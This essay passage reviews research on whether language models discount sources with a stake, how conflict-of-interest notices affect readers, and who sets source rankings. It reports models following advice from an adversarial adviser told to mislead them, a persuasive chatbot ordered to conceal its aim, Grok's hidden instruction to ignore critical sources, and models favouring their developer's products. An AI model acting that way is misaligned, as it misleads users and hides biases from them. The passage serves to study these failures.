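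These figures show that a model's opinion of a product had little to do with its own ratings of the channel's motives, but they don't prove that the models believed the adverts. Differences between the two tests may also explain part of the fall. The invented speakers ranged from strangers to partners, and their bonuses ranged from nothing to $1,000. In the adverts, every speaker was a channel with a sponsor, so the motives probably varied less. The models also had much more to read about the product. Wu and colleagues suggest that the models may have considered how competent the speaker was, which the formula ignores. They didn't test people on the adverts, and people might not have followed the formula either.

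### Agents with a bad adviser

A task with a right answer gives clearer evidence because it shows whether a model's trust did any harm. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave three such tasks to six recent models: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Grok 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. The models had to find a safe download for a video game among websites that carried viruses, pick the best of several second-hand listings without falling for a scam, and choose the one code change out of four that safely fixed a security flaw. The researchers copied the websites and listings from real ones.

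At each step, an adviser played by GPT-5 gave the model a suggestion. The adviser had the right answer and secret instructions to either help or mislead the model.

The models succeeded about 71% of the time without advice and 91% of the time with good advice. Bad advice cut their success rate by about 41 percentage points, with drops of 50 points for websites, 46 for listings and 26 for code. Doing well without advice gave models little protection against bad advice. Claude Opus 4.8 lost only 10 points on code but 75 on websites.

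Robinson and colleagues then asked the models to rate the advised action from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (ideal). Bad advice averaged −0.47 and good advice 0.54. So the models could usually tell that the advice was bad, but often followed it anyway.

There were only 24 tasks, four of them about websites. The adviser was also much worse than a typical interested party, since most companies slant the truth but don't try to steer readers to the worst option. But outright bad advice should be easier to reject than a slanted press release.

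### Slanted abstracts and weak trials

Medical researchers call the slanting of results *spin*. In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how 22 models handle it, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and several specialist medical models. They used 30 abstracts that made a cancer treatment sound good even though the trial had failed to show a clear benefit on its main measure. Other researchers had already written a neutral version of each abstract and shown both kinds to cancer experts. In one pair, the slanted abstract concluded that a treatment was "at least as effective" as its rival, while the neutral one concluded that it was "not more effective".

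On a scale from 0 to 10, the experts rated a treatment's benefit 0.71 points higher after reading the slanted version. The models rated it 3.38 points higher on average, and every model was swayed more than the experts. Some neutral versions added facts, such as death rates, so the wording may not explain all of the increase, but the experts read the same texts.

Yet the models could often recognise spin. When Yun and colleagues asked them whether an abstract contained it, they were right 67% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time. Even the models that recognised spin best were swayed by it more than the experts were. The spin also carried over into summaries the models wrote for lay readers. Three models that read only the summaries rated the treatment 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the summary came from an abstract with spin.

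A second test used 150 abstracts from other fields, such as emergency medicine, with neutral versions written by GPT-4o. The effect was smaller, about two points, and there were no experts to compare with.

This weakness matters most when a system reads only abstracts. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had a model compare how strongly different parts of each paper stated its main claim. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. Wording can also affect judgments of quality. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) describes an experiment by Yang and colleagues on more than 500 unpublished papers. Rewriting the presentation without changing the methods or results raised AI reviewers' scores.

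Models can also trust weak studies too much. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, took 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews and gave 24 models the studies the reviewers had used. The models had to say whether a treatment's effect was higher, lower, no different or uncertain, or whether there was too little data. DeepSeek V3 agreed with the reviewers 62% of the time and GPT-4.1 60% of the time. Across the models, "uncertain" was the hardest answer to get right, because they tended to commit to a definite result. They also did worse when the reviewers had rated the evidence as weak.

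DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study supported the reviewers' conclusion, and 41% when none did. Polzak and colleagues reasonably interpret this as a lack of scientific scepticism, but DeepSeek V3 itself had judged what each study supported, so its misreadings affect the comparison. The models also had the full text of only 114 of the 329 studies. For the rest, they couldn't be sceptical about a flaw that the abstract didn't mention.

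### When someone discloses a stake

Wu and colleagues told the models what each speaker would earn, but the models judged one recommendation at a time. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested whether disclosing a conflict of interest makes a difference when several sources disagree. They showed six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, workplace chats in which four sources gave conflicting figures for a number, such as the percentage of customers that a start-up keeps. The model had to give its own estimate, and they measured how far it relied on one of the sources, an analyst:

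Reliance = (model's estimate − average of the others) / (analyst's figure − average of the others)

If the others average 82%, the analyst says 49% and the model answers 55%, its reliance on the analyst is 0.82. A model that ignored him would score 0, and one that repeated his figure would score 1.

Disclosing a conflict of interest slightly increased reliance, raising this score by only 0.018. Describing the analyst's methods and statistics raised it by 0.445, about 25 times as much.

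The test of disclosure was weak. Some lines stated a clear stake, such as an advertising agency that wanted its fee doubled because of its own results. Others only hinted at one. In the start-up chats, the analyst said he had used the "same model I built when I sourced them", and the AI had to infer that he had proposed the investment himself. In some of the public health chats, the supposed disclosure was that the analyst's method had predicted an earlier outbreak, which is a reason to trust him. Pradhan and Goley also report one overall effect, not a separate one for each source. The result is better evidence that models miss hints, which are all that many real documents contain, than that they ignore a plain statement such as "the manufacturer paid for this study".

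When a paper includes a statement about conflicts, models may take it at face value. According to *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), models that looked for conflicts of interest in cancer research often cited a paper's own declaration that it had none. GPT-5 Nano did this most, and it also wrongly treated university funding as a possible conflict. In the study of social media research described earlier, 42% of the papers with a declaration of no conflicts had a tie to industry.

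### Why models don't use what they know

Pradhan and Goley's chats also give the clearest example of a model failing to apply knowledge it shows elsewhere. In some of them, the analyst reported a margin of error that was dozens of times too small for his 2,400 customer accounts. All six models spotted the problem at least 95% of the time when they reviewed the claim by itself, but in the chat they relied on the analyst nearly as much as when his statistics were valid. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the margin "suspicious" in its reasoning and still decided to give his analysis "significant weight".

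One explanation is that long documents distract models. Wu and colleagues found that the models' ratings usually fitted the formula better for short adverts than long ones, and Polzak and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the studies got longer. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the chats and the cancer abstracts were only a few hundred words long.

Another possible explanation is that a model doesn't check a source unless the task calls for it. Pradhan and Goley looked for signs of this inside two open-weight models. When a model read a claim alone, the researchers could tell from its internal activity whether the statistics were valid. When it read the same claim in a chat, they could do no better than chance. This suggests that the check mostly doesn't happen, although that can't explain the cases in which a model noticed the problem but carried on. The explanation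 also fits the results on advice and spin, where the models did much better when someone asked them the right question.

Robinson and colleagues suspect that training is the cause. Developers train models on people's ratings of their answers, which rewards satisfying the user and may teach a general habit of trust. Pradhan and Goley's evidence counts against this as the main cause, at least for statistics. They tested one family of models, OLMo 3, at four stages of its later training. The models hardly distinguished valid from impossible statistics at any stage, including the first, which came before any training on preferences. Pradhan and Goley suggest that published statistics are nearly always consistent, so a model rarely has to learn to check them. That explanation can't apply to motives, because the web is full of adverts and complaints about them.

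### Which results may not last

Newer models have replaced all those tested by Wu, Yun and Polzak and their colleagues, so the reported percentages and correlations may not describe current systems. The poor results of reasoning models are especially uncertain because o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 were among the first reasoning models.

The gap between a model's judgments and its answers is more likely to last. It appeared in the 2026 models that Robinson and colleagues tested, and *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) reports a similar gap in an even newer model, GPT-6-Astra. The model correctly judged that 98% of a set of research questions were unstudied, but said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. Across 22 models, the more capable ones made better judgments but had larger gaps. The study tested judgments of novelty rather than motive, but it gives little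 reason to expect the problem to disappear as models improve.

Recent models still have difficulty weighing evidence even when nobody is trying to mislead them. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, gave Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol a series of experimental results and asked how likely a biological hypothesis was to be true. Both models ranked true hypotheses above false ones more often than chance, but their probabilities were no more accurate overall than answering 50% every time. A smaller open model trained to give accurate probabilities did better than either. But when the researchers trained a version on two areas of biology and tested it on a third, it kept only 26% to 70% of its performance, depending on the area. A model trained to judge drug companies' motives might similarly do worse at judging those of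 governments.

### Prompts and other remedies

Several of these researchers tried to close the gap without retraining the model.

| Remedy | Tested by | Improvement | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to consider the channel's intentions and incentives | Wu and colleagues | GPT-4o's average correlation with the formula on adverts rose from 0.04 to 0.21 | Still far below its 0.91 in invented scenarios |
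| Warn that advice may be manipulative | Robinson and colleagues | 18 points more success with bad advice | 16 points less with good advice |
| Have the model rate the advised action separately | Robinson and colleagues | 36 points more success with bad advice | 17 points less with good advice |
| Ask whether an abstract has spin, then how good the treatment is | Yun and colleagues | Effect of spin fell from 3.38 points to 1.14 | Smaller gain on the second set of abstracts |
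| Have the model grade the evidence in each study | Polzak and colleagues | None on scepticism | Models still trusted weak studies |
| Tell the model to check that statistics are consistent | Pradhan and Goley | Claude Opus 4.5's reliance on impossible statistics fell by 0.24 | Its reliance on valid ones fell by 0.05 |
| Build the answer from the model's separate judgments | Zyskind | GPT-6-Astra's plain answers rose from 8% to 95% | Tested on novelty, not motive |

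The most successful remedies make the model answer the awkward question in a separate step, then use that answer. General warnings help less. On the code task, the warning about manipulation raised success by less than one point, while the separate rating raised it by more than 22.

Pradhan and Goley concluded that prompts make models sceptical of everything, but in their results Claude Opus 4.5 lost much more trust in the impossible statistics than in the valid ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost about the same amount of trust in both, so a developer would have to test the prompt on each model.

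The separate rating shows why suspicion is costly. Robinson and colleagues' system asks a model three questions in separate conversations: what the adviser recommends, how good that action is, and what the model would do by itself. The model doesn't see the adviser's arguments when it answers the last two. The system then updates its trust in the adviser, λ, which starts at 0.5. For the first piece of advice, the calculation simplifies to:

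λ = 0.5 + v²/4 if the rating v is positive, or 0.5 − v²/4 if it is negative

If the adviser and the model disagree, the system follows the adviser only if λ is higher than the model's usual success rate without advice. If that rate is 70%, the system rejects an action rated 0.5, because that rating raises λ only to 0.56. It would accept a new adviser's first suggestion only if the model rated the action above about 0.89.

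This caution makes sense when half the advisers are saboteurs, as in the experiment. A search system that reads mostly honest labels and filings would need to start with a higher λ.

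## How to tell the reader about a conflict of interest

If developers can't rely on a model to discount a claim because of the source's motive, they can have it tell the reader that the source has a stake in the claim and let the reader decide how much to discount it. This is called *disclosure*. Its supporters point out that readers know what they need the answer for and how much risk they will accept. A system that discloses a stake also doesn't have to present its own guess about a company's honesty as fact.

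Disclosing a conflict of interest leaves the reader with a hard job. For the disclosure to work, according to Cain's doctoral dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, the reader must judge how far the stake affected the claim, correct for it, and also correct for any new problems the disclosure causes.

### Coins in a jar

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in an article also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, argued that disclosure can make matters worse. The dissertation describes their experiment, which involved 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Some were estimators, who saw six jars of coins from three feet away for about ten seconds each and earned more for guessing the value accurately. The others were advisers, who examined each jar closely and sent an estimator a suggested value.

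Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and the rest earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In only some sessions, the estimator saw a note in large bold type under the suggestion disclosing the adviser's incentive. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| Average | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
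|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. Cain suggests that advisers expected estimators to discount the advice and inflated it to compensate, and that they felt freer to mislead people who had been warned. Estimators discounted the disclosed advice by about $2.50 more, but the advice had risen by $4. Their individual guesses were also more scattered, so the average error grew even though the average guess, $18.14, was almost perfect. With disclosure, estimators earned 21% less and advisers earned 24% more.

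The differences in earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Participants also tended to undervalue the coins, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth by accident. A second experiment, with 261 people, avoided that problem by using the sale prices of real houses in Pittsburgh. This time estimators discounted the advice significantly when the conflict was disclosed, which tended to make them more accurate. But advisers again exaggerated more with disclosure. Their average suggestion was about $236,000 without disclosure and $255,000 with it, for houses that had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000.

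In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran another coin-jar experiment, this time with advisers who had reputations to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make the problem worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) reply that many of those experiments made it unrealistically clear that the adviser was lying. Cain has a stake in this, since his own experiments produced the pessimistic result, but the point is fair because most companies slant the truth in ways that are much harder to spot.

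Only part of this applies to AI answers. A drug maker wrote its label before the patient asked her question, so a notice in the answer can't make that label worse. Over time, companies could respond to routine notices by making stronger claims, like the seller who says 70 once buyers learn to subtract ten. Legal penalties would discourage this more in filings than on product pages. The estimators' difficulty does apply, because a reader who learns of a source's stake still has to guess how much to discount its claims.

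Even a blunt warning may not help her do that. Cain also describes an unpublished experiment in which he and Moore asked 112 students questions such as how many people live in the United States. Each question came with a suggested figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some students also read that whoever suggested the figures wanted their answers to be artificially high or low. The suggested figures strongly influenced the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference. If a company's number is misleading, the reader probably needs a better number as well as a warning.

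### When doctors learn who paid for a trial

Doctors might do better than students, since they know that drug companies fund trials of their own products. Kesselheim and colleagues tested this in a 2012 *New England Journal of Medicine* study, which Science-Based Medicine describes at length. They wrote summaries of trials of three invented drugs and gave the trials strong, medium or weak methods. Each summary named as funder either a drug company or the National Institutes of Health (the US government's medical research agency), or named no funder. Each doctor read three summaries, one of each kind.

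The doctors recognised the stronger methods. But whatever the methods, their odds of being willing to prescribe a drug were about a third lower when the summary named a company as the trial's funder than when it named no funder. If half of them would have been willing with no funder named, about 40% would have been willing with a company named. They were about half as willing to prescribe drugs tested in company-funded trials as drugs tested in government-funded ones.

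Kesselheim and colleagues worried that this much scepticism could keep doctors from using good treatments, and argued that a trial's credibility should depend mainly on its methods. David Gorski, the surgeon who wrote the Science-Based Medicine article, thought the doctors' scepticism was about right or slightly excessive. He replied that selective reporting can taint even the best-designed trial, and the evidence on antidepressant trials supports him on this.

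Later experiments found a much smaller effect. Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, showed 354 French family doctors one abstract each, drawn from 75 real company-funded trials. Adding the funder and the authors' financial ties lowered confidence in the conclusion by only 0.4 points out of 10, which could easily be chance. The study was designed to detect only a large effect, so it can't rule out a modest one. Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, gave 395 Dutch psychiatrists an abstract about an invented antipsychotic. They rated its credibility at 4.6 out of 10 with a funding notice and 4.8 without. Yet they strongly agreed afterwards that a drug company can influence a study's results, averaging 8 out of 10. The psychiatrists had the right general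 belief but didn't apply it, like the language models that recognised spin and were swayed by it anyway.

The study designs may explain the difference. Kesselheim's doctors saw three summaries with different funders, so the contrast was easy to notice, while the French and Dutch doctors saw only one and didn't know what the researchers were testing. Accounts differ on whether Kesselheim's doctors knew. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) states that they did, but according to Science-Based Medicine, their invitation described a study of prescribing decisions. An AI answer is more like the single summary, because the user usually sees one answer and isn't thinking about funding.

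The details of a conflict also matter to readers. In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) asked economists and members of the US public how much they believed a research finding, then told them about a conflict and asked how their belief had changed. On average, trust fell by 28%. It fell by 37% when the author had received a $10,000 consulting fee and by 44% when the fee was $1 million, so making the fee 100 times as large made only a small difference. Control over the data mattered more. Trust fell by 52% if a company had supplied the data and kept the right to review the results, but rose by 12% if the company had waived that right. A notice that mentions only "a conflict of interest" therefore leaves out what these readers cared about most. Asking people directly about a conflict draws their attention to it, so the percentages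 are probably higher than for an ordinary reader.

### Labels on chatbots and state media

Experiments with chatbots also suggest that detailed notices work better. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. Without a label, the chatbot moved their views by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. A prominent "AI-generated" label made no real difference, probably because almost everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to conceal its aim. These details gave people new information and roughly halved the chatbot's influence, but their views still moved by 6.3 points.

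*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result. 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong" made people trust it slightly less, but had no clear effect on how right they thought they were or whether they planned to make amends. People may find flattery harder to discount than an argument about policy. The banner also described only what the chatbot might do, whereas the British participants could read what theirs would do.

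Labels have to be visible as well as informative. In *State media warning labels can counteract the effects of foreign misinformation*, Nassetta and Gross (2020) tested labels on videos from RT, a Russian state broadcaster. The labels reduced the effect of election misinformation only when viewers couldn't miss them.

Readers of AI answers often don't check the references. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, watched 12 students judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The students hovered over or clicked on fewer than a quarter of the references in every system, yet were mostly satisfied with the answers. The sample was tiny, but interviews in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) had similar results. People wanted sources but found opening them too much effort, and some suggested showing short quotations instead.

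Layout can help. In *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026), 372 people wrote short essays with an AI research assistant that displayed its sources in one of four ways. When answers contained many citations, people who saw the source details beside the text showed more critical thinking in their essays than people who had to hover, expand a list or scroll to the end. All participants had to cite at least four sources, so they were probably more attentive than ordinary users.

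Readers also don't reliably work out a source's stake for themselves. People interviewed for *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) were wary of citations that advertisers might have paid for, but relaxed about Microsoft's AI linking to Microsoft's own pages, which one called "just basic business".

None of these experiments tested a notice telling readers that a source cited in an AI answer has a stake in the subject. Together, they suggest that such a notice should be specific and appear where people are already reading.

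### Five forms of notice

A fictional company, Ostrel, sells electric bicycles and reports that none of its batteries caught fire in its own tests. An AI system could tell the reader about Ostrel's stake in several ways, and it can combine them.

| Form | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute the claim in the sentence | "Ostrel says none of its batteries caught fire in tests." | The reader may not know who Ostrel is |
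| Name the specific stake | "Ostrel sells the batteries and ran the tests itself." | The reader must guess how much to discount |
| Add an independent finding | "A consumer group tested 40 and one overheated." | Often no such finding exists |
| Say that the search found none | "A search found no outside test." | The search may have missed one |
| Mark the citation | A "seller" tag beside the link | Readers may overlook it |

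Attribution takes only two or three words, so a system can use it freely, much as Wikipedia's editors do. An independent finding, when there is one, is the most useful of the five methods because it gives the reader a replacement for the company's claim. A tag works best when added to the sentence, and only if the reader can see it without hovering.

### One answer in three versions

A user asks whether she can safely charge an Ostrel battery overnight. With no notice, the answer might be:

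> Yes. The Ostrel battery is safe to charge overnight. None of 500 batteries caught fire in testing.

With a vague notice:

> Yes, the Ostrel battery is safe to charge overnight. None of 500 batteries caught fire in testing. Some sources for this answer may have commercial interests.

With a notice that names the stake and what would check the claim:

> Ostrel, which sells the battery, says its own laboratory charged 500 of them overnight and none caught fire. It hasn't published the test report, and I found no outside test. A safety certificate from an independent laboratory would be a better check, and you could ask the shop for one. Until you've seen it, it would be safer to charge the battery while you're awake and nearby.

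The version with no notice is short and doesn't cast doubt on a company that may be telling the truth. But the user can't tell that "testing" means Ostrel's testing, and will probably mistake the claim for the AI system's own conclusion.

The vague notice partly discloses the conflict but leaves out which source has the interest, which claim it affects and what the user should do about it. Cain quotes a similar disclosure in which the broker Charles Schwab warned that the firm, its staff or its consultants "may have" investments in the companies it wrote about. A sentence like that is true of almost any broker, so it mainly protects whoever wrote it and can't help a client decide which advice to doubt.

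The specific notice avoids both failures. It also avoids the estimators' problem in the coin experiment, because the user can ask for the certificate instead of working out how much to discount Ostrel's claim. The drawback is that this answer is about four times as long as the one with no notice.

After naming the stake, an AI system still has to examine the evidence as it normally would. If one Ostrel battery in 1,000 caught fire during an overnight charge, an honest test of 500 batteries would still produce no fires about 60% of the time.

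### Ignored notices, unfair notices and hidden stakes

People stop reading notices that appear everywhere. Claude gave ten references in every answer that Ouyang and Narechania collected, so a system that added a notice to each interested source could easily put several in one answer. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that even their successful disclosure might lose its effect as people got used to it, and a single conversation couldn't show whether it would. A system should therefore save full notices for the few claims that need them.

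A notice can also make readers distrust an accurate source. Most favourable results from sponsored drug trials would probably have been favourable with another funder too, but readers may dismiss them all once they see a company's name. The best way to prevent this is to include facts in the source's favour. For example, a system could report that a drug maker paid for a trial but had no right to review the results. In the survey by Barrios and colleagues, this detail raised trust. If an outside laboratory has confirmed a company's figure, the system can cite the laboratory first and may not need to mention the company's stake.

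Undisclosed conflicts of interest are harder to deal with. The Scientist's *Most Medical Papers Didn't Disclose Industry Payments* describes an analysis of 62 trial reports from two medical journals. Of 118 authors, 106 had received industry payments, totaling $7.48 million. A system that relied on authors' own declarations would warn readers only about disclosed conflicts, so papers with undisclosed ones would appear to have none.

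The researchers found the payments in Open Payments, a US government database, which an AI system could search too. One payment was only $6.36, so the system would also have to ignore trivial sums. Where no such register exists, it can accurately write that the authors "declared no conflicts", but not that they had none. The most common conflict, a company describing its own product, is easy to detect because the system only needs to notice that the author and the seller are the same.

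### When a notice is due

A full notice is due when the answer to all three of these questions is yes:

1. Could the claim be false or slanted?
2. Would the source gain if the reader believed it?
3. Might the reader act differently if she knew the claim was wrong?

| Claim and reader | Could be wrong? | Source gains? | Reader might act differently? | What to write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's list price, for a buyer | No | Yes | Yes | The price |
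| Dr Foster's pills are purple, for a patient | Yes | No | No | The colour |
| Carmaker admits that its brakes failed, for an owner | Yes | No | Yes | The admission, with attribution |
| Company's revenue, for a student curious about its size | Yes | Yes | No | The figure, with attribution |
| Company's revenue, for someone about to buy its shares | Yes | Yes | Yes | The figure, and whether an auditor checked it |
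| Ostrel's battery tests, for an owner | Yes | Yes | Yes | The stake, and what would check the claim |

The two revenue rows differ only in who the reader is, so no list of suspect sources could give the right result for both. A system often doesn't know why someone is asking, but it can assume the answer to the third question is yes when the subject is health, safety, law or a large sum of money, and no for most trivia.

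Models judge sources better in a separate step, so a developer should probably have the model answer the three questions before it writes its response. The developer can then count how many responses contain a notice. If most do, the model is probably answering yes too easily, and users will learn to skip the notices.

If the model can't tell whether a source has a stake, it should attribute the claim and say nothing about motives. A reader can look up a named source, but she can't easily check an AI system's guess about its motives.

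## Who should set the ranking

A notice can only describe sources that a system has already picked, so whoever ranks the sources influences the answer more than whoever words the notices. Every candidate for that job has a stake in the ranking. Developers sell adverts and sign deals with publishers. The companies that deploy their models have products to promote, and users like to hear that they are right. Governments write many of the documents being ranked, and the professionals who rate sources need paying customers.

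### Developers

Only the developer can implement a ranking, because it controls the training, the search tools and the system prompt. Unlike a regulator or outside panel, it can also test a rule on thousands of questions before release and correct it within hours.

OpenAI has put more of its rules in writing than most developers. Its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, gives every instruction one of five levels of authority. Only OpenAI can set rules at the top two levels, *root* and *system*. The lower three levels, in descending order, are instructions from developers who build products on OpenAI's models, instructions from users, and guidelines, which a model can set aside when the context suggests that the user wants something else.

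Under the rule about sources, a model answering factual questions should focus on "evidence-based information from reliable sources" and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. The rule doesn't define "reliable" or rank one kind of source above another. Whether a model treats a drug maker as a reliable source on its own drug therefore depends on training, and readers can't look up the answer.

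Everyone who writes the Model Spec works for OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change, dozens have written parts of the text, and a group from several departments approves the final version. Researchers and safety staff contribute, but so do the legal, communications and global affairs teams. One of the three goals at the start of the 2025 version is to protect OpenAI "from legal and reputational harm". The company doesn't want its models to pursue that goal, but it does want the opening to help settle ambiguities, which would include the meaning of "reliable".

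OpenAI has also promised never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. A hidden instruction to favour an advertiser's website would clearly break this promise. But the promise doesn't cover products that other companies build on OpenAI's models, bias that nobody intended, or preferences that enter through training or the search index. Another rule partly fills the last gap by forbidding models to pursue revenue for OpenAI. In the Spec's example, a user who is short of money asks about upgrading from the free plan, and the model should tell her that the free plan may be enough.

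In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganisation of the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within what remains.

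A new passage explains how a model should use earlier conversations and stored memories to understand what a user wants, which could affect which sources it chooses. This might help the model tell an investor from a curious student, who need different answers about a company's revenue. It could also lead the model towards sources that match the user's opinions, though OpenAI's rules against flattery should discourage this.

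OpenAI publishes the Spec voluntarily, so it could stop. OpenAI says the public version is fully consistent with the behaviour it wants but does not cover all of its internal policies, so a more detailed, unpublished rule about sources could exist.

### Whether models follow the published rules

Written rules matter only if models follow them, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't fully follow its Model Spec. Training can lag behind a new version of the Spec or teach something that conflicts with it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) reported that OpenAI made the same admission about the October revision.

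*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's own test of how well its models follow the Spec. The test uses 596 short conversations that cover 225 points in the Spec. GPT-5 Thinking scores each answer from 1 to 7 five times, and an answer passes if the median score is 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the time and GPT-5 Thinking 89%. Two later models, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking, passed 84% and 87% of the time.

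An OpenAI model therefore marked OpenAI's models against OpenAI's rules. People checked the marking guides, and the company published the test so that others could repeat it. The larger problem for source ranking is that the test has only 596 conversations for 225 points, an average of fewer than three per point. A model could pass every conversation about objectivity and still consistently favour one publisher. Guo and Wolfe also warn that the scores give every point equal weight and that the test uses simple, everyday requests rather than attempts to trick the model.

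Outsiders have run a similar audit. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google satisfied their own companies' published documents. The test used 118 statements from those documents, with 20 prompts for each written with GPT-4.1's help, and each company's own model judged the responses. Anthropic's models satisfied the company's document 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%.

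The comparison is rougher than it looks. Google's rules came from a 2022 research paper about Sparrow, an older chatbot, so they may never have been a promise about the Gemini models in the test. The researchers also chose prompts to draw out a range of good and bad answers, so the percentages don't describe ordinary use. The judges sometimes applied the rules very literally. Under one OpenAI rule, models should prevent imminent harm but give only generic advice, so the judges failed models for explaining how to perform CPR. However, Ahmed and colleagues got similar scores when they averaged the verdicts of three companies' models, so any leniency by judges towards their own company's models probably had little effect.

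The models in that audit are now old, but developers could easily apply its method to sources if they wrote a rule precise enough to test. "Use reliable sources" is too vague, but they could test a rule such as "Name the seller when the only evidence for a safety claim comes from the seller."

### What developers stand to gain

In early 2026 OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT for some American users. It promised to label them, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence the answers' content. Even if OpenAI keeps that promise in every answer, the overall ranking of sources could still be skewed, because a company that earns money from shops has less reason to fix a model that ranks shops too highly.

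AI companies have business deals with some of the publishers whose work their systems rank. OpenAI pays several news groups to use their work, and its 2024 agreement with News Corp was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. Other publishers oppose the company, including the *New York Times*, which sued it for copyright infringement in 2023. Adweek reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had offered some publishers priority placement in ChatGPT's answers, but OpenAI disputed the report. A licence can also improve answers by giving the system the full text of articles it couldn't otherwise read. People outside the company can't easily tell whether a licensed article ranks high because of its quality, its availability or the deal.

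Developers are also the subject of many questions. Under the Model Spec, a model asked for an essay criticising OpenAI should write it without protest. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models says they should assess Anthropic as candidly as they would assess anyone else. There is little evidence on whether models do this. DarkBench, a 2025 test of manipulative behaviour in chatbots, found that some models favoured their developer's products. It concluded that companies had designed them to do so, but a model's answers can't establish what its designers intended. A model trained on a lot of its developer's publicity might behave the same way.

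The clearest cases come from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025 users found an instruction in its system prompt to ignore all sources claiming that Musk or President Trump spread misinformation. A co-founder said an employee had added the line without approval, and xAI removed it. In July 2025 xAI's published prompt included an instruction to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", with a note that Grok did not need to repeat this to the user.

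Days later, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on contested subjects. xAI explained that when Grok was asked what it thought, it reasoned that it had no opinions but belonged to xAI, so it looked up what the company or Musk had said. If that is right, nobody intended the search, so a promise like OpenAI's would forbid the February instruction but wouldn't cover the July behaviour. People caught both because Grok's prompt and some of its reasoning were visible, which is a good argument for publishing them.

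### Deployers

A deployer often knows its field better than the developer does. A hospital can limit an assistant to treatment guidelines its own specialists have checked, and a law firm can limit one to official databases of judgments. A ranking set by the deployer suits its users and is easy to change.

A deployer can also use that power to sell. In one of the Model Spec's examples, a shop tells its assistant not to mention competitors unprompted and to steer customers back to its own products, and the assistant should comply. Most people who talk to a shop's assistant expect this. In another example, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know the developer has replaced the usual neutral stance, but generally allows such changes, subject to its policies against deception.

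OpenAI's justification is that developers who restrict their users too much will lose out to competitors. This reasoning holds for restrictions that users notice. A travel site's assistant that refuses to discuss trains will annoy people, but one that quietly ranks hotels by commission may please them, because they never see the hotels it left out. Competition therefore protects users least where a conflict of interest is best hidden. A deployer that changes the ranking should have to tell its users.

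### Users

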